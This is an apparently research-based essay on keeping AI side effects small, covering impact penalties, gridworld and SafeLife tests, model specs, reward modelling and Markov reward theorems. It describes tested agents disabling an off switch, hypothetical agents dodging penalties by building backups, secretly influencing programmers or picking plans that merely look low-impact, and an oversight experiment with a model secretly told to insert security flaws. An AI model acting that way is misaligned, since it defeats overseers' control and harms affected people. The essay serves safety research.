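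The agent should undo the open door but not the rescue, because the rescue was the point of the task. The 2020 paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline and relies on the task reward to protect the intended effects. If the agent earns reward for every moment the vase is intact, instead of once for lifting it, it would lose reward by putting it back. This works well for the vase, but it requires the designer to know which consequences are part of the task. An AI rewarded for every patient free of cancer could still offset the fall in deaths by killing healthy people. To prevent that, the reward would have to cover the longer lives as well as the cure.

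Both inaction baselines also depend on "doing nothing" having a clear meaning. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that if a car's controller does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. If that crash is the baseline, the car gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the passenger. Following the road would be a better default, but then somebody has to choose a default for every kind of task.

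Chance makes the comparison harder still. Suppose a person who walks into the room knocks over the vase one time in ten. The agent shouldn't stop the person on that occasion, and it shouldn't break the vase itself on the other nine. So it has to compare its effects with what would have happened on each particular occasion, rather than with an average. A programmer can do this in a simulator by replaying the same random numbers, but according to the 2020 paper, it is unclear how to do it anywhere else.

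### What the penalties did in tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 on five small boards. The agent had to avoid:

- pushing a crate into a corner
- bumping into a pacing human
- disabling its off switch
- putting a rescued vase back on a belt
- blocking a pallet that was on its way to someone

An ordinary learning agent failed the first three tests. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed on the off switch and the rescued vase. AUP passed all five when the agent could plan with a perfect model of the board. Without a model, the AUP agent still disabled the off switch, because the effect came too late to be fully measured by a one-step comparison.

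The auxiliary goals in these tests were random. The standard setting used 30 of them, but five were enough to prevent side effects. This supports the idea that many goals depend on the same things, at least on boards this small.

The penalty weight λ had a sharp upper limit of 1, above which agents never finished. This version of AUP divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. Reaching the goal square ends the episode, after which the agent can't achieve any of them, so the penalty for finishing is exactly λ. The reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

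In 2020, the future-task bonus prevented every side effect on three boards when calculated exactly. On a fourth board, with three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory. A neural network that approximated the bonus reduced the average on that board from 3 side effects per episode to about 1.

SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, was a harder test. Cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. A small disturbance can spread across a large area, and a board has billions of possible states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper that introduced the game, called side effects a large, unsolved problem and said impact measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

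Turner and colleagues studied this in 2020. Their agents earned points for building or removing certain patterns, and the reward did not depend on the green cells also on the board. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. For the auxiliary goal, they trained a network to compress each view of the board into a single number, and used that number as a reward. The agents then trained for about five million steps in all, and the researchers compared them with agents that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

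AUP did best on a task in which new yellow cells kept appearing at random. It earned 111% of the ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. On the easiest building task, AUP caused about 28% of the ordinary agent's side effects. On a version with more green cells, it caused 63% and also earned less reward. On the removal task, it prevented only about a quarter of the side effects. When the researchers raised the penalty weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

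They also tried a much cruder penalty, which charged the agent for cells that differed from their starting values. On the three tasks where nothing changed by itself, this did about as well as AUP or better at avoiding side effects, but earned less reward. On the task with the random yellow cells, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing, as expected from the problem with the starting-state baseline.

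A formula that didn't mention green cells still protected many of them, sometimes without hurting performance on the task, which is evidence for the simple core. But the protection varied a lot between tasks that differed only slightly, and the researchers scored the agents on the same boards used in training. The agents in the 2018 and 2019 gridworlds used tables of learned values rather than neural networks, and the SafeLife agents were networks trained only on that game. The results are therefore clearer evidence about the incentives each formula creates than about how a language model would behave under one.

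### Getting round the formula with a second agent

An agent might also avoid a penalty by having something else do the damage. Arbital describes a problem that Armstrong noticed, in which two AIs have the same task and each would take over if the other stopped. Each can calculate that its own impact is close to zero, because the other would do almost the same things if it did nothing. Together they could change the world a great deal while each incurs almost no penalty. A single agent could create this situation by building its own backup.

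The natural reply is to penalize the agent for building the backup. A penalty that simulates delayed effects could do this if the simulation could predict what the backup would later do. But the agent would then be trying to reduce its impact over several tasks, and Arbital suggests that this creates new perverse incentives. For example, the agent could secretly build a system that controls the weather so that its future actions wouldn't disturb it, or influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact.

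A problem similar to the open door arises when the task requires the agent to start a helper program. A stepwise penalty counts the helper's predicted damage only when the agent starts it. After that, the damage is expected even if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to stop the helper. The inaction baseline would give it a reason, but would also bring back offsetting.

### Values hidden in the choice of variables

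Impact measures were originally attractive because they were supposed to work without a list of human values. The hardest objection to answer is that deciding what to measure still depends on human values.

If an AI paints a car pink, the owner will notice the color. If it cures cancer, patients will live longer and use more resources, and hospitals will lose income. Nobody wants the AI to prevent these effects, even though they are large changes. Arbital considers exempting everything that follows from completing the task, but rejects the idea because the exemption would also cover self-replicating paint that consumes the biosphere. Telling these cases apart requires judging which effects people are happy with, and the formula was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

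Arbital then tries a distinction that doesn't rely on values. Almost any way of painting a car will lead its owner to notice, whereas very few will leave behind self-replicating machines, so the agent could be penalized only for consequences that are unusual for the task. But that rule would let an AI shutting down a nuclear power plant release a typical amount of radioactivity, when it should release as little as it can. The article leaves open whether some subtler notion of low impact would work.

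The formulas for small worlds contain similar judgements. Relative reachability averages over all states equally, so a state in which a box is one square to the left counts as much as one in which a person is unhurt. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that designers could weight the states and learn the weights from human feedback, which would make the penalty partly a learned measure of impact. In AUP the judgement lies in the choice of auxiliary goals, which matters a good deal on large boards. When Turner and colleagues replaced their compressed image in SafeLife with a random function of the board, the penalty prevented about half of the side effects on the task with the yellow cells, but on most tasks it reduced them only slightly.

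These formulas can also miss externalities because they measure what the *agent* can still do. Suppose an assistant wipes a colleague's calendar but keeps a copy. It can restore the calendar in a single step, so its own options have hardly changed and its penalty is close to zero, even though the colleague misses a morning of appointments. A designer could instead measure what the colleague can do, but would then need to know who else is affected and what they are trying to do.

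Arbital suggests a more modest use for an impact measure. It could list a plan's effects in order of size and show them to the operators before the AI acts. People would judge which effects are acceptable, and the formula would only have to include every large effect.

### Letting the penalty weight adjust itself

A recent method moves further in this direction by bringing in outside judges. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the shape of the AUP penalty, but replace the auxiliary goals with overseers. An overseer can be anything that gives an action a number, such as a smaller language model that has instructions to look for suspicious code. The agent proposes several actions, including a cautious default a₀, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

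U(a) − λₜ × Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where U(a) is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is, qᵢ(a) is the score from overseer i, and λₜ is the penalty weight at step t.

Nobody has to guess the right weight in advance. After each action the system observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm, and updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η × (ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm that the user will tolerate and η is the step size. If α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a fully harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel out one harmful one. The weight can therefore stay level only if about one action in twenty does harm.

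Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions

average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight so high that the system always picks the default. If λ̄ is 1 and λ₀ is 0, the extra term after 300 actions is about 1.4 percentage points, and it keeps shrinking. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. But the default must always be harmless, every other action must differ from it in at least one overseer's score, and the system must observe the loss after each action. Random errors in the observed loss, or a limited delay, loosen the bound without destroying it.

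In the main experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of coming from a model with secret instructions to insert a security flaw. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch, and each copy saw only four random files from the project. The least thorough patch served as the default.

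| Rule for choosing the patch | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but the tradeoff was poor. With a 5% target, a user would accept five flawed patches in every hundred to gain about two extra solved issues. The weaker reviewers could limit the stronger model to a chosen rate of harm, but only by giving up most of the benefit of its better work.

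The method did better in a text-based adventure game in which some choices are unethical. With a target of 10%, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the average reward fell only from 54 to 49. Overman and Bayati also compared the method with a fixed penalty weight in a gridworld where the number of animals an agent might harm rises and falls with the seasons. At nearly the same rate of harm, the agent earned a total reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one. The fixed weight made the agent too cautious in winter, when there were few animals.

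This solves a problem with AUP, where the wrong penalty weight makes an agent either reckless or inactive. But it assumes that someone has already solved the harder problem of defining and observing harm, since the guarantee covers only the harm that enters ℓₜ. If an assistant cancels a meeting and nobody records the contractor's wasted train ticket, the system counts the action as harmless and lowers the penalty weight. Overman and Bayati also say that the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average over many actions.

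## The view that the goal can be taught by examples or stated in words

If an impact formula needs human judgement, an AI could try to learn that judgement directly. A comment on Arbital's low-impact article, probably by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes an agent that predicts what people would say if it asked them about a change. The agent avoids the change if it expects them to call it problematic. People only have to give the agent enough information to predict their answers, rather than list the forbidden changes.

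Such an agent could cope with some ignorance. If it predicts badly, it will find many changes that people might object to, and it can avoid them or ask first. This works only if the agent knows how unsure it is.

The commenter also argues that a learned judgement should do at least as well as a formula. Suppose the agent can't tell which changes are important to people but can tell which are big, and 1% of big changes are important. It can then give every big change a 1% chance of being important, which is about as much as it could learn from an impact measure. Anything else it learns is an improvement. For example, it might learn that deleting one small file can matter more than repainting a whole car for an owner who asked for it.

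The comment gives three more reasons. Machine learning has a better record than attempts to work out concepts by hand. A learned judgement fits easily into existing systems, while a formula seems to require big changes to how people build AI. And low impact doesn't seem to have a clean definition. The gridworld experiments support the last point, since each of the three baselines got one simple case wrong.

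Yudkowsky, who wrote the article, replied that people can't check everything a cautious agent might flag. He imagines ten checkers who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, or 440 checks in total. If the agent notices a catastrophic effect but ranks it as the 1,000th most worrying item, nobody will look at it that day. He expects any procedure strict enough to catch disasters to produce a huge number of false alarms.

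He also worries about what the agent would learn. Certain patterns of static can fool an image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs. A learned concept of "problematic" could have similar flaws, and a planner searching for plans nobody would object to might find problematic plans that the concept misses. If low impact has a core that people can understand, they could check whether the agent had learned it.

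Suppose the predictor wrongly clears one harmful plan in every thousand plans. An agent that considers a single plan will rarely run into this error, but one that compares 100,000 plans will find about a hundred harmful plans wrongly cleared. If harming others makes the task easier, those may look like the best plans available. So the argument about big and important changes holds for average accuracy, but it doesn't cover the plans a capable agent would pick. The commenter recognised this danger and named as the main concern a move from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter one whose plans may be designed to *look* low-impact.

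### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

When they had this exchange, no AI could reliably say which changes people would mind. By 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could answer many such questions sensibly. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic.

Barnett's argument is about what MIRI called the value identification problem, the problem of giving a machine an explicit function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. In an old essay, Yudkowsky illustrates it with a man who wishes for his mother to get far away from a burning building. A device that grants the wish literally could throw her out of the building. The man also cares whether she is alive, whether she is burned and much else, and Yudkowsky argues that all these judgements together are too complicated to write down by hand.

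Barnett claims that GPT-4 comes close to supplying the function. When someone describes an outcome and asks whether it is good, GPT-4 answers about as reliably as an average person. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 states its judgements openly, so a developer could use them as a score in another system.

Barnett considers the possible objection that average human judgement isn't good enough. He replies that Yudkowsky's essay was about the judgements that "you would make", so it is unfair to demand superhuman moral insight now. He also discusses Soares's example of Mickey's broom and says he doesn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

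Barnett restated his point more simply a year later. Around 2015, many people who wrote about AI safety expected a general AI to follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, but language models usually do what the user meant. He therefore thinks the fear was misguided as a description of current models.

This is good evidence that the goal of minimal externalities can be represented. A current model told about the contractor and his train ticket can identify the problem without being given a definition of "externality". This is weaker evidence that the goal can be scored, because the model judges a description, and someone has to mention the ticket in it.

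### Knowing what people want and wanting it

MIRI's researchers answered that Barnett had misread them. In the comments on Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human will approve of. He considers accurate prediction straightforward in theory but thinks shaping an AI's preferences is hard. The complexity of human values matters because it makes shaping those preferences harder. An unreliable method for putting goals into an AI is more dangerous when the goal has thousands of details than when it is simple.

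Barnett had claimed that MIRI used to regard two things as hard, writing the function and getting an AI to care about it, and that the first had become easier. He had explicitly said that he wasn't accusing MIRI of expecting AIs to misunderstand people. The record partly supports his claim. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to be this good with language so early, though he denies that this removes a major part of the problem.

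Part of the disagreement is about how much a developer now has to put into the AI. Barnett accepted a commenter's summary of his view that a very short piece of code can point to human values by telling the system to ask GPT what is good. Another participant objected that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. Others called this a bad comparison because a stranger is slower than the AI and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model built into the system could draw on everything the system knows.

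That answers the complaint about the stranger, but the system still has to ask the right question. Mickey's broom could ask whether it is good to fill a cauldron for a tired apprentice without mentioning the cellar. A short pointer to human values helps only if the system aims to get an honest answer, and Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to give it that aim.

One participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't hold them. If developers can train a model to flatter people less, they seem to have some control over what it is trying to do. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI on the history, went further and said that current models do care about people's preferences. He considers it an open question whether more powerful systems will care *robustly*, meaning that they don't also care about other things such as accurate prediction, that they learn more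 than how to win approval, and that they still care when they work much harder and longer on a task.

Kovarik's version is more useful than simply contrasting knowing with caring, because people can test it. If a model labels a side effect as bad when someone describes it but causes the same side effect while working, it has information about the goal but doesn't reliably pursue it.

Another comment in the thread argues that concepts such as low impact aren't part of everyday life, so they aren't in the training data "because humans do not have those values". A reply points out that people write about these concepts, so they must be in the data. Both have a point. People often expect a guest to leave a kitchen as he found it or a builder not to damage the neighbour's fence, and a model can learn a lot from such cases. But few people have tried to keep *all* their effects on others as small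 as possible, so the data contain many discussions of that goal but hardly any examples of someone pursuing it.

### How developers now state the goal

Developers have meanwhile begun to write down how they want their models to behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the core of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, as a chain of command, which settles whose instructions apply when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things. The chain of command also covers vague instructions, for which an agent has to fill in the missing details itself while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

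In its October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) presents this control as a precaution against the model's own errors, since a model that changes little does less damage when it is wrong. In the same passage, OpenAI recommends expressing uncertainty and "staying within bounds".

OpenAI published a new edition on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), faithfulness means that the model should work out what people want rather than obey them literally, and use judgement where its understanding is incomplete. When comparing job offers for someone, for example, it may consider that the person once asked for predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

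The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec gives clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals in its principle "Control and communicate side effects". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI also moved the principle from root level, the highest, to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he reports an assessment generated by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

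For side effects that fall on the user, the new rank makes sense. If the manager doesn't care what happens to her old reminders, she should be able to say so. But she could also say that she doesn't care who is inconvenienced when the assistant clears her Tuesday, and that wouldn't mean the contractor had agreed. His protection then has to come from the other values, especially minimising harm. The model must decide whether a wasted train ticket is serious enough to mention, ask about or justify refusing the request.

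Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as an account of character and virtue. Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions when it works on its own, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It also asks Claude not to take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have forbidden, or would forbid if asked.

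This last condition is close to the proposal in the Arbital comment, since Claude has to predict an answer that nobody has given. But it refers to the people Claude works for, not to everyone its actions affect. For harm to outsiders, the constitution lists factors to consider, such as how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. These are roughly the terms of a cost function, but Anthropic leaves the weights to Claude's judgement.

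### From a sentence to a training signal

A model doesn't follow a document just because its developer has published one. OpenAI itself says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new edition and that it is exploring new training methods to help them internalise it, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. Developers can put the text in the prompt or train the model on examples of the conduct it describes. They can also turn it into a reward, and a simple version works like this:

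1. Developers write or collect prompts that bear on a rule, such as a request to cancel one meeting in a weekly series.
2. The policy produces several answers to each prompt.
3. A person or another language model reads the rule and says which of two answers follows it better.
4. Developers train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a number, to agree with these verdicts.
5. The training software adjusts the policy so that answers with high numbers become more likely.

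Developers can skip the fourth step and have the grader score each answer directly. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model makes the comparisons using written principles.

The fourth step usually relies on a simple formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the numbers that the reward model gives to two answers, then

probability that the grader prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

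Training adjusts r until these probabilities match the verdicts as well as possible. Suppose A cancels one meeting and B deletes the series. If graders prefer A nine times in ten, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. If they prefer A six times in ten, the gap is about 0.4. If they split evenly, the gap is zero, and the reward does not push the policy toward either answer.

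The rule can lose some of its meaning at every step. The prompts may cover calendars and email but not shared databases, so the rewards never test the rule there. The grader usually sees only a record of what the assistant did, and it may give credit for the sentence "I have made sure that nobody else is affected" without checking whether it is true.

Graders also have to interpret the rule. If the text forbids unauthorised changes and the assistant clears an expired reminder, one grader may call this a breach and another tidying up. The reward model averages over their readings, although whoever wrote the rule may have meant only one of them.

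More of the meaning can be lost when developers combine several criteria into one score. Suppose they give equal weight to finishing the task, being polite, being brief and making no unauthorised changes. An assistant that deletes the whole series, politely and briefly, meets every criterion except the last. An assistant that can't tell which meeting the manager means, and politely and briefly stops to ask, meets every criterion except the first. Both score 0.75, even though the developers wrote the rule about unauthorised changes to favour the second. Giving that rule more weight would fix this case, but someone has to notice the problem and choose the weight.

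As Turner's chisel comparison suggests, even a perfect score wouldn't ensure that the model follows the rule for the reason given in the document.

This method still has an advantage over older ways of training from human ratings, because developers usually build the reward model from a language model already trained on a great deal of text. The reward model therefore doesn't have to learn from a few thousand ratings what a meeting is or why people resent losing one. Stephen McAleese makes this point in the same discussion, where he doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between what a model predicts and what it prefers. His point supports Barnett on scoring, because a short sentence can now draw on a large amount of knowledge about what people object to. But that knowledge doesn't determine which reading the grader should choose when the sentence has two.

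### When the text supports more than one answer

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and elsewhere, tested how often written specifications leave such choices open. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each force a model to choose between two legitimate values, such as being useful to a business and being fair to the people it affects. They then had twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answer the requests, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value.

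The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Different companies want different behaviour, so this alone doesn't show that any document is unclear. A further test checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Frequent violations of the spec were 5 to 13 times as common on requests that produced high disagreement as on other requests. The researchers traced part of the problem to principles that contradict each other or allow several readings.

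Three language models also judged whether answers complied with the Model Spec, and they often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. If a developer used such judges to train a model on these cases, the reward would depend noticeably on which judge graded the answers. A single judge would give a consistent signal, but the model would learn that judge's interpretation as if it were part of the rule.

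Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to create conflicts, so the results don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one. With externalities, though, the task normally conflicts with other people's interests.

The tests predate OpenAI's 2026 edition, which adds guidance on these trade-offs, but Mowshowitz doubts it helps enough. He says many of the new examples have answers that several reasons would each be enough to justify, so neither a reader nor a model can learn from them what to do in a difficult case. An assistant refusing to save a few seconds by wiping a stranger's files is an example of this kind, because the files aren't the user's, the harm is large and the benefit is tiny. A more useful example would give the manager a good reason to cancel her meeting and the contractor a modest loss, then state whether the assistant should go ahead, tell her about the ticket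 first or offer to move the meeting.

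## Whether a reward function can represent the goal

Even if a specification settled the contractor's case and every case like it, developers would still have to turn those answers into rewards to train a model on them by reinforcement learning. In recent years, researchers have proved a good deal mathematically about whether any set of rewards can rank good conduct above bad conduct in every case.

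Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed an optimistic answer in 2004. According to his reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives step by step. The usual total is

G = r(s₀, a₀) + γ × r(s₁, a₁) + γ² × r(s₂, a₂) + …

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. This reward is Markov, because each r depends only on the present state and action. Earlier events can affect it only if the state keeps a record of them. Markov rewards are standard partly because they make learning easier. The agent can judge a state without knowing how it got there, whereas the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

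### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants, and an agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice can describe her task in three ways:

- as a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable
- as a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
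- as a ranking of trajectories, meaning whole sequences of states and actions

A reward function captures the task if the totals it produces fall in the order Alice wants. For each kind of description, Abel and colleagues prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward captures. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. The state contains only the agent's position, so the reward can't depend on which way the agent was already heading.

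### One payment request, sent once

The same obstacle arises with a simple side effect. Suppose an assistant must ask a coworker for money exactly once, on either Monday or Tuesday, and the state records only which day it is. Let a be the reward for sending the request on Monday and b the reward for waiting on Monday. Let c and d be the rewards for sending and waiting on Tuesday, after any discount. The four possible policies then have these values:

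- value(send, wait) = a + d
- value(wait, send) = b + c
- value(send, send) = a + c
- value(wait, wait) = b + d

The two good policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two bad ones:

value(send, wait) + value(wait, send) = value(send, send) + value(wait, wait)

If both good policies beat both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The sides are equal, so whatever numbers the designer picks, at least one bad policy does at least as well as one of the good ones.

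The designer could settle for one of the good policies, for example by rewarding the assistant for sending on Monday and for waiting on Tuesday. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any one fixed policy, some Markov reward makes it optimal. But if the network is down on Monday and the request fails, the assistant is still rewarded for waiting on Tuesday, and the coworker never hears about the debt.

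The designer could also try to rule out only the duplicate, so that sending nothing is acceptable too. With a penalty of 1 for every request, the totals are 0 for sending nothing, −1 for sending once and −2 for sending twice. All three acceptable policies score higher than the duplicate, but an assistant trained on this reward would never ask for the money. If the designer requires the three acceptable policies to have equal totals, the duplicate gets the same total too.

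One bit of memory removes the obstacle. Let the state also record whether a request has already gone out, and let the designer pay 1 for the first request and charge 1 for a second. Ignoring the discount, the totals are:

| Monday | Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|
| send | wait | 1 |
| wait | send | 1 |
| send | send | 0 |
| wait | wait | 0 |

This reward is still Markov because the bit is part of the state. A real payment app would usually have the bit already, in its list of sent requests. A language model's state includes everything it has written so far, and its developers often score a whole answer at once, so they can easily deduct points for a duplicate. The work-dinner tests gave full marks to a duplicate request because they didn't check for one, not because a reward can't represent that check.

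### Finding the reward, or proving there is none

Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. A policy's expected total is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, where each weight reflects how often, on average, the policy collects that reward. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality, and standard software can solve a system of these. In the payment example, the system has no solution, because (send, wait) must beat (send, send), which requires d to be greater than c, and (wait, send) must beat (wait, wait), which requires c to be greater than d.

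The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows as a power of the problem's size instead of exponentially. But it needs a complete model of a finite environment, and the rewards must be allowed to take any numerical value. If the reward can take only a few values, such as pass and fail, the problem becomes NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it.

The researchers tested how common the obstacle is by drawing random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could capture only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies in a set became less alike. Random sets are a poor sample of what people want, but this trend suggests that a goal like minimal externalities would be hard to capture, because someone who wants a job done without harm to others will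 usually accept many very different ways of doing it.

In another experiment, an agent had to reach a goal square on a grid that also contained a fire, and it slipped sideways 35% of the time. The acceptable policies chose a safe direction whenever the agent was next to the fire and relied on slips to make progress. The agent quickly learned one of these policies from a reward produced by the algorithm. The ordinary reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour, although it seems a natural way to express "get there without burning".

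### What a goal must be like

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the exact conditions under which Sutton is right. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, and between gambles that lead to different histories with given probabilities. Four of their conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

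- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

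A preference that meets all four has a utility function u, which gives every history a number and every gamble the average of its histories' numbers. The designer can then turn u into rewards by paying the agent for each change in it:

reward for a step = u(history including the step) − u(history before the step)

These changes add up to the utility of the whole history minus the utility at the start. For the payment request, let u be 1 if the assistant has sent exactly one request and 0 otherwise. The first request raises u from 0 to 1 and a second lowers it back to 0, so the rewards are 1 and −1, as in the table.

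A reward function can represent any goal that meets the four conditions, provided the reward is allowed to depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues warn that this can require complete memory of the past, which may be more than any real agent or observer has.

For a Markov reward, the preference must meet a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a step, and let t·A be the history in which t comes first and A follows. The condition is that

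u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

for some γ(t) between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse it. The payment task breaks this rule when the state has no memory. After waiting on Monday it is better to send on Tuesday, and after sending on Monday it is better to wait.

Some harms to other people also depend on history. Suppose the harm to a colleague equals the square of the hours she loses. Her first lost hour then adds 1 to the harm, while her third adds 9 − 4 = 5. Skalse and Abate prove that with ordinary discounting (γ of at least 0.5), a Markov reward can't in general apply this kind of curve to the total of another Markov reward, and can only rescale that total or shift it by a constant. Memory is enough here too, because if the state records her lost hours, the designer can set a penalty of 5 for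 the third.

### When memory doesn't help

Some goals break the first four conditions, and then even a reward that depends on the whole history can't represent them exactly.

Completeness is demanding because it rules out goals that leave some things incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives the example of breakfast and a walk on the beach, which may have no common measure. Korinek and Balwit's social alignment has similar gaps, since it covers only the comparisons on which people agree. A reward function could respect all of those comparisons, but it would also rank everything else, because any two numbers can be compared. This distorts the goal, though only modestly in practice, since an agent that has to choose between two plans will pick one even if society has no view.

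Limits on expected harm violate the independence axiom. Suppose an assistant may take up at most one hour of other people's time on average. Plan A is worth 5 and takes none of their time. Plan B is worth 10 but takes two hours, so the limit rules it out and A is better. If the assistant instead tosses a coin, carrying out the plan on heads and doing nothing on tails, the toss is worth 2.5 with plan A and 5 with plan B. Plan B now takes one hour on average, which the limit allows, so B is better. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that no utility function reproduces such a ranking.

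It isn't obvious that a designer should want this ranking, because the coin toss doesn't help the colleagues who lose two hours when it lands heads. A fixed penalty for each hour lost avoids the reversal and is easy to write as a reward.

An absolute ban on a harm violates continuity. If no benefit justifies any chance of the harm, no mixture that includes it can be as good as an ordinary safe outcome. A reward function can attach a huge penalty to the harm, but an agent that maximises the expected total will still accept a small enough chance of it. This is the right behaviour for most externalities, since an agent that accepted no risk of harm would do nothing.

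Skalse and Abate studied such trade-offs by giving the agent several reward functions at once. There could be one for the task and one for each person it affects. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the combined ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum. The formula V − λ × [w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …] passes this test if V and each cost are themselves totals of Markov rewards. Except in degenerate cases, these rules fail it:

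- Do the task as well as possible, and use harm only to break ties.
- Make the worst-off person's result as good as possible.
- Keep one total above a threshold, and then maximise another.

Losing the tie-breaking rule matters little, because it would let Mickey's broom flood the workshop to make a full cauldron even slightly more likely.

Protecting the worst-off is a more attractive goal. Suppose an assistant must choose which of two colleagues gives up an evening. If it picks one, that person's expected loss is a full evening. If it tosses a coin, each person's expected loss is half an evening, so a rule that minimizes the worst expected loss favours the coin. But the coin toss leads to one of the same two outcomes, so its expected reward is the average of their rewards. If the outcomes are equally good, tossing the coin can't earn a higher expected reward than picking someone, even if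 the reward function takes the full history into account. Penalizing the agent for the largest individual loss at the end works for a designer who cares only about how things turn out, but not for one who wants people to have fair chances.

### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate also identify "modal tasks", which concern what is possible as well as what happens. In their example, the agent must always be *able* to return to where it started, though it doesn't have to go back. They note that work on side effects fits naturally into this category, and the penalties for closing off options in Krakovna's and Turner's gridworlds are examples.

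Suppose one calendar program keeps deleted meetings in a bin and another erases them at once, but the two look identical to the assistant. A designer who wants the assistant to avoid irreversible changes needs to penalize deletion only in the second program. An ordinary reward can't do this because it depends only on the state and action, which are the same in both. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as a modal task does in any one environment, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. Abel and colleagues prove a related theorem about their own kinds of task, which may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but none that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will work may therefore be unable to write the reward in advance.

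The designer could add "this program has a bin" to the state, but would have to think of every such feature beforehand. A more general solution is to give the reward function access to a model of the environment:

reward = R(s, a, τ)

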